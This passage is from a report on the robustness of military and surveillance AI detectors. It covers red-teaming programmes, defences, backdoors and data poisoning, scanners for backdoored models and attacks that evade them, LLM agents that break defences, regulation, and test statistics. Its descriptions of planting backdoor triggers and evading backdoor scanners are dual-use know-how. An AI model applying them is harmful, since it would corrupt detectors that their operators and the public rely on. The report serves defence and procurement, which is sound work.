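Hidden test clips measure how well a system finds the targets its owner thought to include, but an opponent looks for cases the owner did not think of. A red team, a group asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses, looks for those cases first and reports them to the owner. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes in this area. GARD developed defences for AI models, and SABER sends a red team against whole battlefield systems.

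### GARD and SABER

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019, saying that existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, describes attacks that are becoming more complex, need less knowledge of the target and work better against countermeasures.

GARD's researchers released their testing tools to the public. DARPA (2021) describes the main tool, Armory, as a virtual platform where researchers run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again. Such tests allow a fair comparison between two defences, but they can't include attacks that haven't been designed yet.

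DefenseScoop (2024) reports that budget documents showed DARPA's GARD programme winding down in fiscal 2024, and that DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and digital noise. "State-of-the-art" only compares GARD's defences with other defences, many of which have failed, so a buyer can't infer a miss rate from it.

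SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) responds to the lack of field evidence about attacks on AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which introduced the programme in March, notes that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratory conditions. The programme's web page, *SABER*, adds that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risk to battlefield systems remains "largely unknown". The public record from Ukraine likewise contains no confirmed combat use of a computed pattern, but the risk could still be large.

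SABER's red team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will need to consider effects on several sensors, not just one. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about the system. RAND did the same with a small image classifier and found that secrecy gave little protection. SABER could show whether that holds for a complete vehicle.

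Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. He described four stages over about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a repeat of the exercises with drones, and a write-up of the team's tactics and procedures.

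SABER was still at an early stage in late 2026. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If Bastian's timetable runs from Kitware's award, the ground exercises will end around June 2027 and the drone exercises around March 2028. No results appear to be public yet. DARPA may keep the most useful ones secret, since an opponent would learn from them which attacks work.

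### Five defences and their costs

Academic studies give more figures on defences than DARPA's public statements do, but many of these studies test models that label whole images rather than draw boxes around objects.

The best-established defence is to train the model on attacked images. Developers compute an attack on the current model, add the attacked images to the training set with the correct labels, update the weights, then repeat the process on the updated model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to CIFAR-10, the set of small images that RAND later used. Accuracy under a white-box attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the error rate on those images more than doubled.

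Stronger attacks developed since then have lowered the 45.8% by only a point or two. But the training covered only faint changes spread over the whole image. In the *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* experiments, retraining a modern detector only partly restored its performance against patches.

A second defence looks for a suspicious region, blanks it out and runs the detector on the rest of the image. According to Liezenga and colleagues, each common way of finding the region has a weakness. Software that smooths out noisy areas struggles with natural-looking patterns. A model trained to outline known patches struggles with new ones. Methods that look for unusually complex texture need clean images from the same setting to decide how much complexity is normal.

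*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2023) avoids having to find the pattern by running the detector many times on the same image, each time with a different part covered, and merging the results. If one of the covers hides the whole pattern, the pattern cannot affect that run. For some objects, the researchers could prove that no pattern within set limits would hide them, even if the attacker knew about the defence. The share of such objects was roughly two to six times as high as with earlier provable defences, and ordinary performance dropped by about 1%. The proof assumes a pattern of limited size. The defence does not help with a truck painted all over, because covering the paint also covers the truck. Running the detector many times per frame may also be too slow for a drone's computer.

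A third approach processes the image at several scales and combines the answers. This could help because a pattern can lose its effect when its size in the image changes, as RAND found, but an attacker who expects this can compute a pattern that works at all the scales. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed such a defence for image classifiers, and it did well against standard attacks. Later that year, a group including Nikolić and Carlini designed an attack specifically for it, which reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 62% to below 15%.

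Combining different models had a similar result in the clothing experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The separate visible and thermal detectors resisted patterns computed on a fused detector, but not a pattern computed against all the designs together. Using different models is therefore a good defence against an opponent who knows about only one of them, but it produces more false alarms if either model can raise an alert.

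The last defence flags unfamiliar inputs for a person to check. AutoDetect, the TNO method, does this for training images. A small network learns to compress and rebuild slices of normal images. If it rebuilds a slice badly, the slice probably contains something the network has not learned. On TNO's small collection of vehicle images, AutoDetect separated tampered images from clean ones better than existing methods. The network can learn from non-military images, which helps when military images are scarce. However, Liezenga and colleagues point out that military targets are also rare, so software that looks for anomalies may flag an image only because it shows a tank.

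Running such a filter on live video would add to the reviewers' work. If the filter flagged 1% of the vehicles in the running example, it would roughly double the number of images to check. Informed attackers have also beaten many filters. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten of the detection methods they examined.

### Why old attacks flatter a defence

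Suppose that *A* is the set of all attacks an opponent could make and *T* is the smaller set used in a test. Then:

$$\min_{a\in A}\ \text{detection rate}(a)\ \le\ \min_{a\in T}\ \text{detection rate}(a)$$

The left side is the detection rate under the opponent's best attack, and the right side is the lowest rate seen in the test. A test can therefore overstate the system's performance against the best attack but cannot understate it. The gap is likely to be largest when every attack in *T* is older than the defence, because the designers of those attacks targeted other models. A defence can defeat them just by differing from those models, as current detectors did with the old adversarial shirts.

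Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 defences published at leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them against informed attackers. The team chose the 13 as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but it shows that developers often stop too early when they attack their own work.

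A buyer can check the results of such a test in two ways. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack on the same system, the white-box attack was badly built, since an attacker with full knowledge of the system can always use the black-box method. If the red team's success rate was still rising when its time ran out, the final figure depends more on how long the team had than on how strong the defence is.

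### Backdoors and poisoned training data

All five defences are designed for attacks that begin after delivery. An attacker who reaches the training process earlier can build the weakness in. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a backdoor put into a common object detector during training. When a printed mark, the trigger, appeared together with a person, the detector labelled the person "teddy bear". Without the mark, or with the mark on any other object, the detector gave the correct label.

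A surveillance system that raises alerts only for people and vehicles would ignore a teddy bear, so this wrong label would have the same effect as a miss. The article shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably it works at different distances or in different light, because it gives no success rate.

The share of training data an attacker must tamper with varies widely. For military vehicle detectors, Liezenga and colleagues needed a substantial share of the training images and questioned whether the attack was practical. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 1% was enough for a recommendation system based on a language model, and other work with rates as low as 0.005%. These lower figures come from other kinds of model, so they are no substitute for testing the detector in question. In a small military collection,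 even a substantial share may be only a few hundred images, which one contractor could supply.

A separate risk is that a developer who retrains a public detector on military footage will keep a backdoor that someone else put there. Reese and colleagues note that BadNets, the work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, showed that backdoors could survive retraining for a new task.

Some evidence suggests that both outsiders and insiders can gain access to models and training runs. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models. They reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them. Separately, a ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Neither case involved a surveillance detector, but a detector's developer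 may depend on similar services and training code. A developer can reduce the risk by recording where each file came from, storing a digital fingerprint of it and checking that fingerprint before every training run.

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) extends the argument from single models to military strategy. As armed forces base more decisions on AI analysis of large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a way to fight. The paper lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI systems to support military decisions, and warns of serious consequences for civilian uses of data too. It discusses why opponents would corrupt data, not how often they do, but it suggests that a risk assessment should cover data collected after delivery. If a detector's owner retrains it every month on new footage, an opponent has a new chance each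 month to influence what it learns, for example by moving decoys past the cameras. The people who label the images would then have to recognise the decoys.

### Scanning models for backdoors

A buyer who receives a finished model usually can't inspect the data used to train it. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to investigate whether software could find a backdoor by examining the model alone. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

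NIST, the US standards institute, trained large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams, who had not seen the test models, submitted software to detect the backdoors. NIST ran the software on isolated computers, so no one could adjust it during a test or look for backdoors by hand.

The teams settled on two main methods of detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the scanner can learn from similar models known to be clean or tampered with. The other, trigger inversion, searches for a change to the input that makes the model fail as a backdoor would. It needs more computing power and was arguably the more successful in the competition.

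ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, correctly classified about 94% of 594 models, 290 of which had backdoors. Scanners adapted from image classification were right on 61%, and calling every model clean would have been right on 51%. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model. Some of the older scanners would have averaged 50 hours, far beyond the ten minutes allowed in one round. ODSCAN came first in the harder of the two rounds, which had more varied models and data, with a score of 0.926. This means that if NIST picked one clean and one tampered model at random, ODSCAN would rate the tampered one as more suspicious about 93% of the time.

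A scanner of this quality would still raise many false alarms in ordinary procurement, because few models on offer are likely to contain a backdoor. If 10 out of 1,000 models had one, and the scanner misclassified 6% of backdoored models and 6% of clean ones, it would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models along with about 59 clean ones. Only about one warning in seven would be correct.

Some of these false warnings point to real weaknesses. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training images, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. A flagged model is therefore worth investigating even if nobody tampered with it, but a scan alone does not justify accusing the supplier.

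Like other defences, the scanners did best on the kinds of attack they had been prepared for. The report describes frequent overfitting to the details of a particular round. One participating team developed GRASP, an attack that evaded gradient-based trigger inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

Scanners also had trouble with weaker backdoors. In a test with language models, four scanners had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier test on models that answer questions, the typical drop in score was small, under 0.05 on the same scale. Results for image detectors may differ from both. An unreliable backdoor could still be useful to an opponent, since a trigger that works half of the time would hide many vehicles.

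A defender who finds a backdoor may still not know what to look for in the field. One TrojAI team used image-generating software to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures, and entered this method in a competition that used a classifier with known backdoors. A hundred people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Between 17% and 92% chose correctly for four triggers that were small patches, but the average was 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, for four that changed the style of the whole image.

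Removing a backdoor is even harder. Several methods reduce its effect, but Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean. They also note that discarding an expensive model is often impractical. For a detector at a sensitive site, rebuilding the model from images of known origin may still be better than accepting that uncertainty. If rebuilding is impossible, a second sensor with separately developed software limits what one backdoor can hide.

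### AI agents as attack developers

Attacking a defended model used to require a specialist who could read research code, find the weak step and write a new attack. Language models can now do part of that work. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini defeated a published defence with GPT-4 writing all the attack code under his direction. The experiment showed that AI could save an expert time, but the expert still had to decide what to try.

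*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can break defences for image classifiers without that direction. Each agent receives a defence's code and has to produce images that defeat it. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects. Another, based on a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Research code is often long and badly documented, which may explain much of the difference.

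These rates date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at programming, so the rates are best read as a minimum. Even a 21% success rate matters to a defender, because agents are cheap to run and an opponent can try them on many systems. A buyer should no longer assume that only a state laboratory could adapt a published attack to a new detector.

The benchmark covers digital attacks on code that the agent can read. It does not measure whether an agent can obtain a military detector, or whether the agent's attack pattern will work once printed, hung on a truck and filmed through haze. Those steps still require access, materials and outdoor trials. Bresnick and Probasco mention reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, but that is a different task from designing an attack on a detector.

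Defenders can run the same agents against a new defence overnight as a cheap first test. A defence that fails isn't ready for a human red team. Passing shows only that the agent used did not find a way through, so the test needs repeating when better agents appear, even if the detector has not changed.

### Reporting each attack separately

Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a border gate, faced a similar testing problem. People can hold up a photograph, play a video or wear a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well such systems resist fakes, deals with this by treating each type of fake separately. For one type *s*, the error rate is:

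$$\text{error rate}_s=\frac{\text{fakes of type }s\text{ that the system accepted as genuine}}{\text{all attempts with fakes of type }s}$$

The tester reports this rate for each type of fake and describes the system's resistance by the highest rate among fakes that take a similar level of effort. The tester separately reports the share of genuine users the system wrongly treats as fakes, because a system that rejected everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. The table shows an invented example.

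| Type of fake | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Video on a screen | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Mask | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All attempts together | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

A supplier could use the average to claim that the system stops more than 96% of attacks, but an opponent would choose to use a mask and get through two times out of five. The average also depends on how many attempts of each type the tester made. Adding another 1,000 photographs with the same 1% error rate would lower the average error rate to 2.2% without any improvement to the system.

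Surveillance detectors could use the same scheme. The attack types might include ordinary camouflage, unfamiliar paint, printed patterns made for another model, patterns made for this one, decoys, and clothing designed for thermal cameras. Each type needs its own miss rate or false-alarm rate and, where the attack covers part of the target, the rate for a size-matched control. The ordinary false-alarm rate at the same threshold should be reported with these results, because a supplier can reduce every miss rate by lowering the threshold.

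Reporting results by attack type makes testing more expensive. Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate for one type is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, so a buyer with six types would need about 1,800. Few buyers can afford that many outdoor runs, so most will have to focus on the types their opponent is most likely to use and accept wider margins of error for the rest. The scheme also covers only listed attacks, so a red team should have some time free to look for types that are not in the table. Any that succeed should be added for the next test.

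## What rules require and what buyers should ask

A buyer's duty to run such tests depends largely on how the detector will be used. The US military must test an armed drone's detector against an opponent's countermeasures, but that rule does not cover the same detector on an unarmed drone. From December 2027, European Union (EU) law will require some civilian systems to resist manipulated inputs, but it exempts purely military systems. None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate, so the buyer has to write one into the contract.

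### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) binds the department's organisations and, through their contracts, its suppliers. It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its methods in response to the system, so a test that used only old adversarial patterns would hardly meet this requirement. The armed services must also design AI in weapons to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

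In comments published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre notes that the earlier wording was "ensure" and calls "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The new phrase is also more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure that a system will work against a method an opponent has not yet chosen.

The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets on their own, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The second group includes weapon systems whose software points out possible targets to the operator, so a truck detector on an armed drone needs this testing. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so an unarmed reconnaissance drone and a perimeter camera are exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to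 a strike as a weapon system. That would bring in many detectors that are now exempt.

The directive also puts more emphasis on false alarms than on missed detections. It describes minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to target. False alarms can lead to such attacks, while missed detections can't. The general requirement that the system work as expected still covers misses, but a surveillance buyer who copies the directive's language should add a separate limit on them.

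Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive does not define how large that change has to be, so a developer who retrained a detector on striped trucks could argue that the old approval still applied. Before fielding, officials must also verify that developers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

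In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, which are elsewhere in the directive. Congress now requires the department to report each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration, according to an Emerging Technology Observatory summary that a second editor had not yet checked.

### What changed in 2026

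On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Anyone citing the 2023 wording in a contract should first check that it is still in force.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act for 2027. The draft would make the review process a legal requirement and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the data missing from public accounts of the war.

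The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final act, so buyers should treat these provisions as proposals.

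Section 1512 of the act for 2026, which is already law, requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering, data leakage and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires a framework of security requirements for AI that the department buys. Both deal mainly with computers, data and model files, so a contractor could probably satisfy them without testing a detector on footage of a vehicle painted to evade it.

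DoDM 5000.101, a Department of Defense manual from December 2024, sets procedures that the department must follow in operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook from February 2025 gives non-binding advice on testing such systems during development.

The Pentagon has fewer people to carry out either. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The division that promotes the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

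That article describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets or process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had found risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished this memo from a department instruction.

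### The UK and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so, unlike the US directive, it covers an unarmed surveillance detector. The published Part 1 is a directive that ministry staff must follow, but suppliers must comply only where a contract requires it. JSP 936 makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to manage its risks from design to disposal. It leaves the number of trials and the acceptable miss rate to each project.

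NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. Under the principle of reliability, members commit to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life. The 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy adds the aim of a shared testing system for the alliance. These are political commitments and set no minimum test score, but allies who buy the same detector could use them as a reason to agree on one test plan and pool the results. Each would still need some trials of its own, because a detector tested in Norway may perform differently in Greece.

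### Civilian buyers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty to guard against deliberate evasion. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the safeguards must cover poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to make a model fail. The supplier must also declare accuracy in the system's instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the robustness the supplier tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

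Whether a detector is high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes systems that detect people in border control, so a border camera with a person detector qualifies. A gun detector in a school probably does not, because the list's education entries mainly cover admissions, grading and exam monitoring. Airport scanners come under separate aviation-security law. EU officials must take Article 15 into account when they write new technical requirements for AI in that equipment, but the article does not bind scanner suppliers directly.

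The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A supplier that sells the same perimeter detector to an army and a border police force therefore still has to comply for the police version. The army could ask for the same technical file at little extra cost.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, including border detectors, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A public body that signs a contract before the duties apply can't rely on the Act and should copy the duties it wants into the contract.

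The European standards body ETSI has published a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles include testing before release, recording the sources of data and models, and retesting after major updates. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract requires it. The standard covers general good practice, so a supplier could follow it and still sell a detector that misses many trucks under camouflage netting.

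US civilian buyers have no comparable federal law on AI evasion. Their main protection is the law against deceptive claims, and the Evolv case shows that regulators might enforce it only after schools have bought the equipment.

### Questions that need evidence

The rules identify risks that buyers should consider, but do not specify what evidence would be enough to show that a system has addressed them. The table lists nine questions for buyers and the evidence that would answer each.

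| Question for the supplier | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attacks did testers try, and who were the testers? | A dated report for each type of attack, with the testers' employer, time and access to the model, and results for a harmless object of the same size |
| How does the detector perform at our sites and on our sensors? | Misses and false alarms in new footage from the buyer's cameras, at the threshold the buyer will use |
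| What was the worst result? | Separate counts for each distance, type of weather, time of day and attack, along with the average |
| Where did the data and the model come from? | A list of image collections, labelling firms and starting models, with versions and file fingerprints |
| May we attack the system and share the results with our staff? | A contract clause that allows both without asking the supplier each time |
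| What does the system record? | A sample export with raw video, scores below the threshold and the model version |
| How long does it take to retrain and re-approve the detector? | The log of a timed exercise, from the first new images to an approved update in service |
| What do the sensors and safeguards share? | A diagram of power, network, clocks, computers and models, and a list of the trial vehicles that each sensor missed |
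| What will we do if we have to switch the detector off? | A drill without it, with the number of staff needed and the targets they found |

A supplier can truthfully list many attacks that its model resisted, even if they were all easy to resist. The buyer should therefore ask what the testers knew about the model and whether they could change their methods when an attack failed. If the supplier chose and paid the testers, the buyer also needs to see the unfavourable results.

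The Pentagon already requires some software developers to keep records like those in the fourth row. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. The instruction covers AI as a programming tool, so it does not apply to a detector merely because the detector uses AI, but a buyer can put a similar requirement in a contract. A supplier who started from a public model may be unable to identify every image used to train it. The buyer then knows that part of the training record is missing and can spend more on testing for backdoors.

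Suppliers have good reasons to restrict red-team tests. A leaked result could help an attacker, and a test attack on a shared online service might disrupt other customers. Testing a separate copy avoids that disruption, and a ban on outside publication reduces the risk of a leak. The contract should still let the buyer send results to the operators, maintenance staff and reviewers, because they are the ones who can act on them. Buyers should also ask earlier customers what went wrong. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the defence and homeland security departments, and recommended that all four start to collect such lessons systematically.

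Keeping raw video is expensive. A camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so 200 cameras produce roughly 260 terabytes a month. An operator could keep everything for a few days, and after that only the alerts, the detections that scored just below the alert threshold and a random sample. Privacy law may set a shorter limit at civilian sites. The contract should state who owns the recordings, because the buyer will need them to investigate missed detections and to test the next version of the system.

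Retraining a model is often faster than getting the update approved. US teams reportedly retrained algorithms overnight in 2022, but approval can take months. Buyers therefore need both figures from a supplier to judge how long an update will take.

"People will watch the cameras" is rarely a workable answer to the last question. Checking all 100,000 vehicles in the running example at thirty seconds each would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. A realistic fallback might be an earlier version of the detector, an alarm triggered directly by the radar, or a patrol at the few places that matter most. The buyer needs the right to keep the earlier version and should check that it still runs.

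### How many trials are enough

Suppose a detector reports every vehicle in *n* independent trials. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate consistent with that result is:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector misses no vehicles in 60 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. With no misses in 300 trials, the limit is 1.0%. A supplier's report of "no misses in 60 trials" therefore does not rule out a detector that misses one vehicle in 21. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so summer trials with plain trucks give no limit for snow or for painted trucks.

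A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one vehicle in 60. Allowing a miss or two is fairer to the supplier but requires more trials. Passing the test in any row of the table would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no more than 5%.

| Misses allowed | Trials | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes |
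|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The buyer and supplier have to choose the row before the test starts. If the supplier can ask for 33 more trials after missing a vehicle in the first 60, a poor detector gets a second chance to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Few field tests have 60 independent trials, because driving the same truck past the same camera ten times mostly repeats one result. A common correction divides the number of trials by:

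$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of passes per vehicle and ρ (rho) is the correlation between passes of the same vehicle, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With six vehicles, ten passes each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 60 passes are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. The limit then rises from 4.9% to about 17%. If all ten passes of each vehicle gave the same result, the test would amount to six trials and the limit would be 39%.

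Splitting the trials by condition also makes the result for each condition less certain. If the 60 trials cover six conditions with ten trials each and the detector misses nothing, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one condition is 26%. But if it misses three vehicles, all in snow, the average miss rate is 5% and the rate in snow is 30%. The 30% rate applies to an opponent who can wait for snow. A buyer with a small budget should run a few trials in every condition first, then concentrate the rest on the one with the worst results. Only the later trials should count towards the final figure for that condition, since the early results may have been bad by chance.

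False alarms are easier to test for because ordinary traffic provides the trials. In the running example, half of the alerts would be real if the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,500. To show that its rate is below that, the detector would have to process about 31,500 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. At 100,000 vehicles a day, that takes less than eight hours, although the test should be spread over several days and kinds of weather.

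### Fielding early or testing first

At one trial every ten minutes, 300 trials take 50 hours of driving, and a test that covers several attacks and seasons can last a year. Pentagon leaders and some members of Congress disagree about whether armed forces can wait that long.

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda in January 2026 that set an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In September, Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approving officials must use another service's test results when commanders face the same threat, and can give temporary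 approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected version in November, so buyers should work from that text.

Under the larger plan, a new command for autonomous warfare would begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

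The argument for fielding a detector early is strong where opponents adapt quickly. If testing takes a year, opponents may have new paint schemes and decoys by the time it ends. Early users also supply images that no developer could have collected, as they did for Project Maven in 2017. Until testing ends, soldiers have to rely on the old detector or on none.

Senator Ruben Gallego made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth about the rewriting of Directive 3000.09. He warned of risks to US and allied troops and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if a new version sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). The concern has good technical grounds. Developers learn about false alarms from early use, but very little about misses. Borrowed test results can also mislead, as the Air Force found when it gave its targeting model data from a new sensor.

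Who should do the testing is also in dispute. The Senate committee's draft would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command could work faster because they would know the systems and the users, but they would answer to a commander whose main task is to get those systems into service.

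A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that 10 hostile vehicles pass each day and that a full test of an update takes 30 days. Suppose also that the update has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it miss 80% of these vehicles, and that the test would find this fault. The table gives the expected number of missed vehicles over the 30 days.

| Situation | Test first | Field at once, fault unnoticed | Field at once, fault found after 3 days |
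|---|---|---|---|
| New paint: old detector misses 40%, sound update misses 10% | 120 | 51 | 40 |
| No new threat: old detector misses 10%, sound update misses 8% | 30 | 46 | 27 |

When new paint has badly weakened the old detector, fielding the update at once is better, even if a fault in it goes unnoticed. When the old detector still works well, fielding the update early is better only if the operator can find a fault within days and return to the old version. Driving 20 test vehicles past the cameras on the first day would probably reveal a fault that cut detections from 18 to about 4, but not one that affected only the opponent's paint.

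Recorded footage can shorten the testing of a new detector version. If the buyer has kept raw video of 300 earlier trials, the new version can process it overnight. Any vehicle that the old version found and the new one misses needs an explanation. The operator can then run both versions side by side at a few sites before switching the rest. Neither step replaces new outdoor trials against an informed attacker, because the recordings contain only patterns made to fool earlier detectors.

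The calculation includes only missed detections. A faulty update can also raise false alarms, and if one of those leads to a strike on a bus, finding more trucks the next day does not make up for it. The danger grows as people do less of the checking. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although a Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Early fielding is therefore easier to justify for a perimeter camera whose alerts go to a guard than for the same detector on a weapon.

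## Carrying out the risk assessment: a worked example

A test report shows how often a detector fails under chosen conditions. To decide how far to rely on the detector, its owner also needs to know who would exploit a failure, what harm would follow and how long the weakness would last. This example uses a fictional fuel depot with a four-kilometre fence, 30 fixed cameras and a detector that alerts a guard when someone comes near the fence. Patrols drive along the fence every night. All figures are invented, and a real site would have to replace them with its own.

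### Seven questions

The first four questions below come from the threat assessment that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The other three add harm and time.

1. Does the opponent want to interfere with this task? Yes. Alerts and damage to the fence suggest about four hostile approaches a month.
2. What can the opponent plausibly do to change the detector's output? It can reach the ground outside the fence but not the depot's computers. The supplier started from a public model, so the opponent could obtain a close relative of the detector.
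3. What would that cost the opponent? The answer differs for each method.
4. What can the defender do in reply, and at what cost? The depot can retrain the detector, buy a ground radar or add patrols.
5. What follows from a miss? One unseen approach in 20 ends in damage, which costs $2 million on average.
6. How long would a new weakness go unnoticed? About 30 days.
7. How long would a repair take? About 10 days.

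The assessment can end at the first question. If a camera only counts free parking spaces, nobody gains by fooling it, and the owner only needs to consider ordinary errors.

### Comparing the opponent's options

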